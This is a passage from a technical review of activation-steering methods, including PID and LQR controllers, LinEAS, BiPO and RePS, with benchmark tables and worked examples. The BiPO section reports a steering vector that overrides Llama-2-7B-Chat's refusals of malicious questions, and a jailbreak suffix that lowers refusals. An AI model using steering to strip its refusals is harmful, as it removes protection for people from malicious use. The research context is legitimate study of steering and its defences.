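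| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 / 9.0 | 0.04 / 23.0 | 0.34 / 12.7 | 0.66 / 376 | 0.12 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 / 6.7 | 0.72 / 7.9 | 0.70 / 7.6 | 0.66 / 8.1 | 0.12 / 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 / 8.3 | 0.78 / 8.0 | 0.96 / 7.9 | 0.20 / 8.8 | 0.14 / 9.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 / 8.3 | 3.64 / 10.0 | 3.52 / 9.0 | 0.60 / 8.2 | 0.12 / 9.0 |

PID-AcT produced less toxic text than Mean-AcT on only two of the six models, by at most 0.12 points, but its perplexity was lower on all six, which suggests that it disrupted the models less. The advantage Nguyen and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on tuning.

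Run-time PID reduced toxicity on every model but made two of the smaller ones incoherent. A-LQR avoided the worst of the incoherence. The two methods share a target and differ mainly in whether they plan for later layers, so comparing them helps show the effect of planning.

Whether run-time PID or A-LQR worked better depended on the model. Skifstad and colleagues tested both methods at varying strengths on highly toxic prompts, and measured toxicity and the share of distinct word pairs in the output, which is low when text is repetitive. On Gemma-2-2B, run-time PID could reach 0.4% toxicity with a share of 0.58, compared with 1.0% and 0.56 for A-LQR at its highest strength. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR did better, with 1.3% toxicity and a share of 0.55, compared with 2.7% and 0.54 for run-time PID.

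With directions from RealToxicityPrompts, A-LQR also cut Llama-3-8B's toxicity on a different dataset, the Jigsaw collection of web comments, from 7.2% to 0.24%. Skifstad and colleagues tested no other steering method on Jigsaw, so the result doesn't show that feedback caused the drop. The method is also slower, at 34 tokens per second instead of 47 on the same model.

Other controllers apply feedback across generation steps instead of layers. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a PID controller steered the pitch and duration of generated music and degraded the music less than fixed-strength steering did in three of five settings. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies such feedback to robot control and caps the steering strength, because stronger edits made the robots worse at their tasks.

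### Robots with moved cameras and grippers

World-action models control robots by predicting future video frames together with the robot's movements. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered three of these models on simulated tasks such as putting two objects in a basket. They turned the camera, changed the gripper's starting position or added noise to the images.

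Their controller, WA-LQR, applies the same kind of feedback in a 64-dimensional summary of the activations. They compared it with adding a fixed difference-of-means vector. The table gives the average success rates.

| Model | Change | Unsteered | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
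| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

On Cosmos-Policy, feedback did best when the camera or gripper had moved. Each average there covers 150 attempts and has a standard error of about 4 points, so its 10-point lead over the fixed vector when the camera had moved is suggestive but not conclusive.

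The fixed vector did better against image noise on Cosmos-Policy, but only in a narrow range of strengths. The robot succeeded 67% of the time at a strength of 0.1, 33% at 0.15, and never at 0.2. The 67% is the best result from a search on the same tasks used in the comparison, which favours the fixed vector.

Neither method helped much on LingBot-VA. The fixed vector over-steered it, lowering success under image noise from 59% to 38%, while WA-LQR left success roughly unchanged. Hong and colleagues had expected steering to work poorly on this model because activations from normal and disturbed runs barely separated in a three-dimensional projection. Across models and tasks, gains from steering tended to be larger when the activations separated better.

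These changes are out of distribution for the robot models but not entirely for the steering, because Hong and colleagues fitted each direction on examples of the same kind of change. Most tests applied the direction to a new task. A camera direction fitted on one Cosmos-Policy task raised success on another from 57% to 83%, but on a third only from 10% to 13%. Hong and colleagues had chosen groups of tasks whose activations responded similarly, so the results don't show that a direction will transfer to an arbitrary task.

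### What feedback can correct without a global loss

Feedback during fitting can correct overshoot from earlier edits and a gap that keeps recurring in the same direction. Run-time feedback can also adjust for prompts that start at different distances from the target, which probably explains why WA-LQR did less harm than a fixed vector on LingBot-VA. PID steering needs no backpropagation because it only compares averages.

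Like any sequential fit, PID steering can't revise an early edit, whereas optimising a global loss can. The integral term helps with the next disturbance only if it resembles past ones. If the disturbance changes direction, the accumulated correction makes the error worse. The linear-quadratic regulator accounts for later layers because it minimises one objective over all layers, though it uses a linear approximation of the model. Good results from A-LQR and WA-LQR are therefore evidence for planning across layers as much as for feedback.

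A controller also corrects only the error it measures. PID steering compares averages, so, like AcT, it misses differences in how coordinates combine. A-LQR and WA-LQR measure the activation along one direction, and reaching the desired value there doesn't guarantee the desired output. For an anti-steerable prompt, reaching that value accurately would reliably produce the wrong effect. On Qwen-2.5-14B, A-LQR raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53% to 76%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 79% to 72%.

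A run-time feedback controller pushes any activation that falls short of the desired value, even on unrelated prompts. Avoiding this requires a separate rule for when to steer, such as a learned gate on the steering strength.

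## LinEAS, all layers fitted under one loss

For LinEAS, short for linear end-to-end activation steering, Rodríguez and colleagues kept the maps of Linear-AcT, which rescale and shift each coordinate separately, but adjusted all of them together to lower a single loss that covers every layer. This lets LinEAS change early edits throughout fitting, whereas a sequential procedure can't change an early edit once it has fitted it.

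The preprint of *LinEAS* tests four language models, and the conference version (2025) revises some of its results. Maiorca, a co-author, reproduces the revised experiments in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026).

### The loss and how to minimise it

At each layer, the loss compares steered source texts with unsteered target texts, one coordinate at a time. It pairs the sorted values as AcT does and averages the squared differences. This average is the squared Wasserstein distance. For a layer with $d$ coordinates and $n$ texts on each side,

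$$\Delta(U, V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde U_{ik} - \tilde V_{ik}\big)^2 .$$

Here $U$ holds the steered source activations and $V$ the unsteered target activations, with one row per text. The tilde means that each column is sorted in increasing order. The preprint describes sorting along the other axis, which would mix up the coordinates. Maiorca's version corrects this.

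Like AcT, this loss does not capture differences in how coordinates vary together. But Maiorca reports that it gave more robust estimates and better steering than Sinkhorn divergences, which compare whole activation vectors.

The total loss is the sum of $\Delta$ over all layers. A single fitting step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of source texts through the model with all the current maps in place.
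2. Compute $\Delta$ at every layer and add up the results. The target activations never change, so one run of the unsteered model supplies them for the whole fit.
3. Backpropagate the sum through the frozen model to get a gradient for every scale and shift.
4. Move every scale and shift a little way against its gradient.

In the toxicity experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times on all 32 texts per side, starting with a learning rate of 0.1.

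The third step is where LinEAS departs from Linear-AcT. For the first map's shift $b_1$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b_1}\sum_{\ell}\Delta_\ell = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} J_{\ell,i}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \Delta_\ell}{\partial \xi_\ell^{i}},$$

where $\xi_\ell^i$ is the steered activation of text $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $J_{\ell,i}$ is the Jacobian of everything between the first edit and that activation, including the later maps. A mismatch at layer 20 therefore changes the map at layer 1.

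The loss sums raw squared differences across layers, so a layer whose activations are ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. In the residual stream, where activations grow with depth, the last layers would dominate the fit. This may be one reason LinEAS worked best when applied after normalisation layers.

### A worked example with shifts only

Take the source values 0 and 2 and the target values 1 and 5 again, with a second layer that squares its input, and allow only shifts. After a first shift of $b_1$, the values are $b_1$ and $b_1 + 2$, and their squares are $4b_1 + 4$ apart. The target values at the second site, 1 and 25, are 24 apart. A second shift can't change this distance, so only the first map can get it right, by using $b_1 = 5$. But the best shift for the first site is 2. If the second shift always lines up the averages, the total loss is

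$$\big[(b_1 - 2)^2 + 1\big] + 4(b_1 - 5)^2,$$

with the first site in the square brackets and the second site after them. The minimum is at $b_1 = 4.4$, and the second shift is then $-17.16$.

| Fit | Shifts | Values at first site | Values at second site | Total loss | Output for a new input of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2, 11 | 2 and 4 | 15 and 27 | 101 | 11 |
| Sequential | 2, 3 | 2 and 4 | 7 and 19 | 37 | 3 |
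| Global | 4.4, −17.16 | 4.4 and 6.4 | 2.2 and 23.8 | 8.2 | −11.4 |

The global fit matches the first site less well, with a loss there of 6.76 instead of 1, but matches the second almost perfectly. This happens because the second site contributes most of the gradient for $b_1$. When both shifts are zero, that gradient is $-84$ from the second site and $-4$ from the first.

The last column applies the same shifts to an input that wasn't in the fitting data. Without steering, an input of −2 gives an output of 4. The sequential shifts change this to 3 and the global ones to −11.4, although a squaring layer can't produce a negative output by itself. The global shifts only work as a pair, because the first makes the squares too large and the second subtracts the excess, by an amount that is right on average for inputs of 0 and 2. For −2, the first shift gives 2.4, whose square is only 5.76, but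 the second still subtracts 17.16.

A lower global loss therefore does not imply either more or less robust steering. The affine map $2a + 1$ fits the data exactly, and extending it to a new input of 3 would give 49 after squaring. For that input, the global shifts give 37.6, the independent shifts 36 and the sequential shifts 28, so the global fit comes closest to 49 here.

Joint fitting can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, because the loss may have several. This example has another minimum at $b_1 = -5.2$, where the total loss is 65.8, worse than the sequential fit. Gradient descent from zero finds the better minimum if its steps are small, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in a deep model.

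The global fit has a lower loss than sequential fitting on the fitting data only because the maps are too simple. When the maps include slopes, sequential fitting already brings the loss to zero in this example. In a real model, affine maps can't match every coordinate exactly, so a global fit can probably trade off errors between layers.

### Editing only a few coordinates

Because one loss covers all the maps, LinEAS can also choose where to intervene. Rodríguez and colleagues add a penalty, called a sparse group lasso, for moving away from the identity map:

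$$\gamma\sum_{\ell}\Big[\lambda_1\big(\lVert \omega_\ell - 1\rVert_1 + \lVert b_\ell\rVert_1\big) + \lambda_G\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\lVert \omega_\ell - 1\rVert_2 + \lVert b_\ell\rVert_2\big)\Big].$$

The $\lambda_1$ term sums absolute values, which favours leaving individual coordinates unchanged, while the $\lambda_G$ term uses the length of a layer's whole vector, which favours leaving entire layers unchanged. The number $\gamma$ sets their overall weight.

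Ordinary gradient descent makes small parameters smaller but rarely makes them exactly zero. LinEAS therefore follows each gradient step with a proximal step, which acts on the deviations from the identity, $\omega_\ell - 1$ and $b_\ell$. It first moves every entry towards zero by a threshold, and any entry smaller than the threshold becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.05, an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.15 and an entry of 0.03 becomes 0. Then it multiplies the layer's remaining vector $z$ by

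$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert_2}\Big).$$

If $z$ has length 0.5 and $\tau = 0.1$, every entry shrinks by a fifth. If its length is below 0.1, the whole vector becomes zero. A layer drops out of the intervention when this happens to both its scales and its shifts.

On Qwen-7B with 32 sentences per side, Rodríguez and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 and found that they could cut the share of edited coordinates from nearly 100% to about 1% (about 1,000 coordinates across the steered sites) while keeping the reduction in toxicity. Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy also moved closer to the unsteered model's. With 1,024 sentences per side, editing between 1% and 5% of coordinates was enough.

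The LinEAS paper also maps which layers survive a strong group penalty in Gemma2-2B for five concepts, including elephants and football. The same few layers stood out for every concept, though they varied with the settings. In some settings they were layers 14 to 16, in the middle of the model, and in others they were layers 5, 8 and 9.

The number of steps mattered as much as the penalty. After 100 steps, steering barely reduced toxicity. By 10,000 steps, perplexity and MMLU accuracy had steadily worsened, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The last 9,000 steps presumably lowered the loss on the 32 sentences, so in this case a closer fit under the global objective gave a worse model.

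### Toxicity with 32 sentences per side

For the main test, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted each method on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. Both prompt sets differ from Jigsaw, so every score measures the same target behaviour on a dataset that was not used for fitting.

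The table gives the percentage of outputs that the classifier flagged, first for RealToxicityPrompts and then for the harder collection. The last column shows a reinforcement-learning baseline, which trains a small set of extra weights. This baseline has a large advantage because its training reward comes from the same classifier used in the test.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
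|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.0 / 23.1 | 1.9 / 18.2 | 1.5 / 13.9 | 1.1 / 12.7 | 1.1 / 7.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.0 / 13.4 | 1.2 / 7.2 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 0.7 / 4.0 | 0.8 / 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.3 / 18.6 | 2.8 / 15.2 | 2.2 / 11.1 | 2.3 / 12.1 | 2.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.9 / 25.2 | 3.0 / 20.7 | 2.3 / 16.0 | 1.9 / 15.4 | 1.3 / 6.6 |

LinEAS did little damage to the models, raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 0.7 and lowering MMLU accuracy by less than one point on every model. Linear-AcT had similar effects. ReFT, which learns low-rank edits to the residual stream, and CAA vectors applied at every layer both did too much damage. On DeepSeek-7B, ReFT raised perplexity from 8.5 to 52 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 48% to 36%. ReFT and CAA are meant for paired examples, which this task doesn't have.

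Instructing the models to continue the text in a non-toxic way slightly lowered toxicity on the harder prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction raised toxicity in three of the four models, including Qwen-7B, where it rose from 3.9% to 6.8%.

On the harder prompts, LinEAS clearly beats Linear-AcT only on Gemma2-2B. If the reported deviations are standard deviations over the four runs, its lead is about nine standard errors on Gemma2-2B and a little over one on each Qwen model. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT did slightly better on both collections, and Rodríguez and colleagues call the two methods similar. The runs varied the generation seed and the sample of prompts, so the deviations may not reflect how much the results depend on which 32 sentences were used for fitting.

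The reinforcement-learning baseline performed much better than LinEAS on the harder prompts for three of the four models. LinEAS matched it on RealToxicityPrompts for Qwen-1.5B and Gemma2-2B, where few toxic outputs remained.

Fitting took 4 seconds for ITI, 16 for Linear-AcT, 564 for LinEAS and 5,940 for reinforcement learning. Maiorca gives revised times on Qwen-7B of 37 seconds for ITI, 30 for Linear-AcT, 500 for LinEAS and 27,300 for a different reinforcement-learning baseline. LinEAS may not always take this long, since Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in the published code that 50 steps with a higher learning rate give good results for most image styles.

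The revised results leave out DeepSeek-7B and show a larger lead for LinEAS on Qwen-7B. On the harder prompts, the flag rate for LinEAS hardly changed, at 15.0%, but the rate for Linear-AcT rose from 16.0% to 21.6%. The new Linear-AcT figures closely resemble those in the preprint for interventions after normalisation layers. Maiorca still names the attention output as the intervention site, so the reason for the change is unclear.

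### The same sites for every method

The main comparison varies both the method and the type of layer, because each method ran at the type that worked best for it overall. LinEAS ran after normalisation, while ITI and Linear-AcT ran at the attention output. Gemma2-2B has two such normalisation layers per block, so LinEAS had 240,000 parameters on that model and Linear-AcT had 120,000. On the other models, the two methods had the same number of parameters.

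The preprint also reports both methods at both sites. The table gives the percentage flagged on the harder prompts.

| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT, after normalisation | LinEAS, after normalisation | Linear-AcT, attention output | LinEAS, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
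| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 20.6 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 13.6 |

After normalisation, LinEAS was clearly better on all four models, and it kept MMLU accuracy between 0.7 and 2.3 points higher on each. The maps have the same form, number of parameters and fitting data, so this is good evidence that the fitting method matters at these sites. It also means the extra parameters don't explain LinEAS's lead on Gemma2-2B.

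At the attention output, LinEAS has a smaller advantage. It left 2 to 3 points less toxicity than Linear-AcT on three models, but more toxicity on Gemma2-2B. On Qwen-7B, the reduction came with higher perplexity than Linear-AcT (12.5 versus 10.8) and lower MMLU accuracy (71.3% versus 73.6%). On RealToxicityPrompts, the two methods were about equal.

Linear-AcT made Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B more toxic than they were without steering when it was applied after normalisation, possibly because of where these models normalise. In Gemma 2, the normalisation layers rescale what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream. In Qwen and DeepSeek-7B, the layer with the corresponding name rescales the MLP's input, so an edit there reaches the stream only through the MLP's response. Backpropagation accounts for this response, but a local fit does not. If this explanation is right, a global loss helps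 most where the effect of an edit is hard to predict from the edit itself.

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that LinEAS is much more robust to the choice of layer. The table supports this, but robustness to layer choice is different from robustness to new prompts.

### Combining two interventions

Another experiment comes closer to testing how maps behave on activations unlike those they were fitted on. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate maps for five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), using 50 sentences about each concept and 50 about generic situations. They then applied two maps in a row at every layer of Gemma2-2B. For a single coordinate, the combination is

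$$T_2(T_1(a)) = \omega_2\omega_1 a + \omega_2 b_1 + b_2 .$$

The order matters because reversing it gives the constant $\omega_1 b_2 + b_1$. The second map receives activations that the first has already changed, but neither was fitted with the other in place.

The steered model wrote 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each combination, and another language model judged which concepts appeared.

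| Method | Concept present, one map | A given concept present, two maps | Both concepts present, two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| LinEAS | 0.73 | about 0.52 | 0.16 to 0.19 |
| Prompt naming both concepts | – | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Linear-AcT did better than LinEAS with one map but was almost useless with two. For fishing and elephants, only 2 of its 200 texts contained both concepts, and both were barely readable. LinEAS produced 25 texts containing both concepts, and the published examples are mostly coherent. This is the paper's best evidence that jointly fitted maps tolerate a disturbance better.

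Smaller edits could also explain this pattern. LinEAS induced single concepts less often, which suggests that its maps change activations less, and two small edits disturb a model less than two large ones. Running Linear-AcT at a lower strength, so that it also reached 0.73 with one map, would have tested this explanation.

Sparsity slightly improved the rate for both concepts, from 0.16 to 0.19. Two maps that edit different coordinates of a layer can't interfere at that layer. If each edits 10% of the coordinates, chosen independently, only 1% receive both edits. The maps can still interfere at later layers, where their effects mix.

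### Steering images

LinEAS also works on image generators. In the revised experiments, Maiorca and colleagues used it to remove 15 concepts, such as fisheye views, robots and a low-polygon style, from the images of DMD2, a one-step text-to-image model. They used 32 prompts per side.

ITI, Linear-AcT and LinEAS removed the concepts from the images about equally well, with 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 on a score of how much of the concept remains. LinEAS changed the rest of the image less than the other two did. Its steered images scored 0.66 for similarity to the unsteered ones, where 1 would mean identical, compared with 0.45 for Linear-AcT and 0.24 for ITI.

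The two scores are only informative together, because a high similarity score can mean that the edit was weak. When LinEAS edited only the query and key projections of the attention layers, similarity rose to 0.94, but more of the concept remained than with edits after all normalisation layers.

In a user study, ten people each compared 100 sets of images and chose the image in each set that best combined prompt and style while staying faithful to the unsteered image. They preferred LinEAS 63% of the time, Linear-AcT 24% and ITI 12%. Since they were judging style, these images probably had a style added rather than a concept removed. In a separate study of text continuations after toxicity steering, users preferred LinEAS in 58% of cases, Linear-AcT in 18% and ITI in 12%.

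Maiorca also reports the unexpected result that inverting the fitted maps, so that each coordinate $x$ becomes $(x - b)/\omega$, tends to turn removal of a concept into its addition, and vice versa. The loss does not train the maps to do this, and Maiorca speculates that the effect reflects strong structure in the activations.

### Is separate fitting to blame for poor generalisation?

In the preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues write that the suboptimality of fitting each layer separately "is to blame for poor generalization". Maiorca's version says only that it may limit generalisation. The abstract of *LinEAS* still states that locally tuned maps cause unintended shifts out of sample and calls the new loss more robust.

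The amount of fitting data offers a way to test this. A method that ignores later layers makes an error that more data can't remove. An error that comes from having only 32 sentences shrinks as the sample grows. The preprint repeats the toxicity comparison with 1,024 sentences per side, again with each method at its preferred site. Flag rates on the harder prompts were:

| Model | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
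|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 15.5 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 10.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 18.2 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

Linear-AcT was now slightly ahead of LinEAS on three of the four models. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS still beat Linear-AcT, but ITI did better than both, with 52% MMLU accuracy, even though it fits every layer separately. These results contradict the preprint's caption, which says that LinEAS wins on these prompts by a large margin.

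In the revised version, the authors varied the sample size from 1 to 1,024 sentences on Qwen-7B. They found that LinEAS had the advantage with little data and gave stable results with 32 or more sentences.

The pattern is similar on TruthfulQA, where Rodríguez and colleagues fitted the maps on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Each cell gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, then on MMLU.

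| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT, 32 samples | LinEAS, 32 samples | Linear-AcT, 1,024 samples | LinEAS, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 37.8 / 74.3 | 32.2 / 59.2 | 40.1 / 73.9 | 42.6 / 73.8 | 39.6 / 73.9 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 30.2 / 61.0 | 27.2 / 32.1 | 32.3 / 60.3 | 32.9 / 60.2 | 31.8 / 60.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 21.2 / 53.0 | 24.9 / 27.6 | 24.2 / 52.1 | 25.7 / 51.4 | 23.8 / 52.4 |

With 32 samples, Linear-AcT badly damaged all three models, while LinEAS left them almost intact. With 1,024 samples, Linear-AcT recovered and had the highest TruthfulQA accuracy on every model, so its earlier failure came mostly from the small sample. The two methods were also applied at different sites here, Linear-AcT after all normalisation layers and LinEAS after only some of them.

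LinEAS got no better with 32 times as much data, and its TruthfulQA accuracy fell slightly on all three models. Something other than sampling error seems to limit it, possibly that training stops after a fixed number of steps, before the maps have fully matched the target.

Stopping early may also explain part of LinEAS's success with small samples. Linear-AcT computes its slopes and shifts directly, so the full error of a small sample affects every coordinate. LinEAS approaches its solution gradually, and the damage after 10,000 steps suggests that stopping at 1,000 protects it. Linear-AcT ran only at full strength, with no comparable restraint. By default, Linear-AcT also leaves values outside the range of the fitting texts unchanged, which with 32 texts means at least 6% of ordinary values. LinEAS has no such limit.

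A fairer test would minimise the same distance by gradient descent, for the same number of steps and at the same sites, but separately at each layer. Any difference from LinEAS would then come from fitting the layers together. Rodríguez and colleagues don't report this test, so their large lead after normalisation could come from joint fitting, from gradient descent or from both.

The claim about unintended shifts would also need a direct measurement, such as $\Delta$ at every layer when each steered model processes new toxic comments. This would show whether separately fitted maps drift further from the target on new text than on the fitting text. The flag rate on fresh Jigsaw comments would also be useful, since a method generalises poorly only if it does worse on new datasets than on new samples from the old one. The toxicity experiments include neither measurement, so the downstream shift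 on new prompts is inferred from scores for general ability and for output on other datasets.

LinEAS also has no control set, so any protection for unrelated prompts comes from the small number of steps and the sparsity penalty. A later extension adds a loss on a control set.

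## Vectors trained on what the model writes

LinEAS assumes that the output will change as intended when the activations do, an assumption that a loss on the output doesn't need. Most of the methods below train one vector at one layer, so they can show what an output loss achieves without training several layers jointly.

### From the text back to the vector

Suppose an edit adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream after block $\ell$, at every token position. One training step works as follows:

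1. Run the model, with the current vector in place, on an instruction followed by an example response.
2. Compute a loss from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of that response.
3. Backpropagate the loss through the frozen blocks, down to block $\ell$.
4. Move $v$ a little way against its gradient.

If the model has $N$ blocks and $h_k$ stands for the residual stream after block $k$ at all positions, the gradient is

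$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \alpha \sum_t \left[ J_{\ell+1}^{\top} J_{\ell+2}^{\top} \cdots J_N^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_N} \right]_t ,$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of block $k$ and the sum runs over token positions $t$. Every block after the edit contributes a factor, which is why the loss accounts for later layers even when only one layer has an edit. The Jacobians also change as the vector grows, so training takes account of effects such as normalisation shrinking the prompt's content.

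A difference of means is computed without these factors. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the later layers ignore the first but add 2 to the score for the wanted response for each unit of the second. If the difference of means is $(3, 0.5)$, adding it raises the score by 1. The gradient of the score is $(0, 2)$, so training on an output loss changes only the vector's second coordinate. A vector of the same length in the gradient's direction raises the score by about 6.

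The simplest output loss is the language-modelling loss. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y^c$ that contains the target concept $c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_v\big(y^c_t \mid x,\, y^c_{<t}\big),$$

where $p_v$ is the steered model's probability and $y^c_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. During training the model reads the example response, in which the concept may already have appeared. In use it has to continue its own text. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by scoring text that the steered model generates.

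The language-modelling loss rewards anything the example responses have in common. If another model wrote them all, the vector can learn that model's tone as well as the concept. A preference loss reduces this problem by comparing each response with one that lacks the concept.

### BiPO

Cao, Zhang and colleagues introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). They found that an answer letter may not match what the model goes on to write. In one test, they asked Llama-2-7B-Chat whether to keep some buried gold secret, filled in the letter for "yes" and added a CAA vector for wealth-seeking. The model then recommended honesty. CAA builds its vector from the activation at the answer letter, so that activation may not represent the behaviour the letter stands for.

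BiPO uses whole responses instead. Let $y^+$ show the target behaviour and $y^-$ the opposite, and let $d$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The loss is the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( d\beta \left[ \log\frac{p_{dv}(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{dv}(y^- \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)} \right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $p$ is the unsteered model's probability, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may depart from the unsteered one. When $d = 1$, the loss rewards the vector for making $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$. When $d = -1$, the model runs with the vector subtracted, and the loss rewards the reverse. The same vector thus learns to work in both directions.

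On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding a BiPO vector raised the share of malicious questions the model answered from 0% to 73%. Adding a CAA vector or a difference of means from free-form responses left it at 0%. When the questions included a string of characters optimised to break refusals, the unsteered model answered 16% of them. Subtracting the BiPO vector reduced this to 0%, subtracting the free-form vector reduced it to 3%, and subtracting the CAA vector had no effect. The free-form results suggest that replacing answer letters with whole responses isn't enough by itself, although the layer for the free-form vector was also chosen by a different rule.

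Cao and colleagues found that steering caused almost no loss of general knowledge. MMLU accuracy was between 45.4% and 46.0% with steering, compared with 45.9% without it. They tested four persona vectors but not the vector that overrides refusals.

### RePS and a worked preference pair

BiPO measures progress relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that this is the wrong standard for unusual behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. The unsteered model finds such a response very unlikely, and steering is supposed to change that. Their loss, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two responses under the steered model only:

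$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x),$$

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\ 1\big).$$

Here $y$ is the plain response, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The weight $\beta^+$ still depends on the unsteered model, and is larger when the concept response is less likely under that model.

A second term trains the vector for suppression. It uses the model with the steering direction removed, $h - \max(0, h^{\top}u)\,u$ with $u = v/\lVert v \rVert$, and prefers the plain response:

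$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y|}\log p_0(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p_0(y^c \mid x),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability after removal and $\beta^-$ is $\beta^+$ with the two responses swapped. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$.

To see how the two losses differ, take the instruction "How can I make a cake?", a plain recipe, and a recipe that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Each response has 20 tokens. Partway through training, the log-probabilities might be:

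| | Plain recipe | Bridge recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | −20 | −60 |
| Steered model | −30 | −40 |

The bridge recipe's log-probability has risen by 20 and the plain recipe's has fallen by 10, so the BiPO loss with $d = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 30) \approx 0.05$, down from 0.69 at the start. The weight on its gradient has fallen to about a tenth of the initial value, so BiPO has nearly stopped training the vector. Yet the vector doesn't work, because the plain recipe is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the bridge recipe under the steered model.

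For RePS, $\beta^+ = 40$ and

$$\Delta^+ = \tfrac{40}{20}(-40) - \tfrac{1}{20}(-30) = -78.5 .$$

The first half of the loss is therefore about 78.5, down from 119 without steering, and its gradient has full weight. If removing the direction restores the unsteered probabilities, then $\Delta^- = -1 + 3 = 2$ and the second half is only 0.13.

The numbers also suggest that RePS is less of a preference loss than its name implies. When $\Delta^+$ is this negative, $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$ is almost exactly $-\Delta^+$, so the first half of the loss is almost a language-modelling loss on the bridge recipe, with 40 times the weight of the term for the plain recipe. The comparison between the responses matters more when the concept is less unusual.

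### Scores on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares such methods on 500 concepts per layer. Each concept comes with 144 training examples, half of which contain it. In the test, steered models respond to new instructions from AlpacaEval, a separate collection, and the benchmark scores the responses for concept, relevance and fluency on the 0-to-2 scale. For methods with an adjustable strength, it uses five instructions per concept to choose the strength and another five to score the method at that strength.

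The table combines these scores with later ones from the RePS experiments. The Gemma 3 columns use fewer concepts and longer responses, so scores are comparable only within a column. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that learns small changes to the weights.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
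| LoRA, language-modelling loss | 0.710 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Vector, language-modelling loss, fixed strength in training | 0.072 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Vector, language-modelling loss, varied strength in training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

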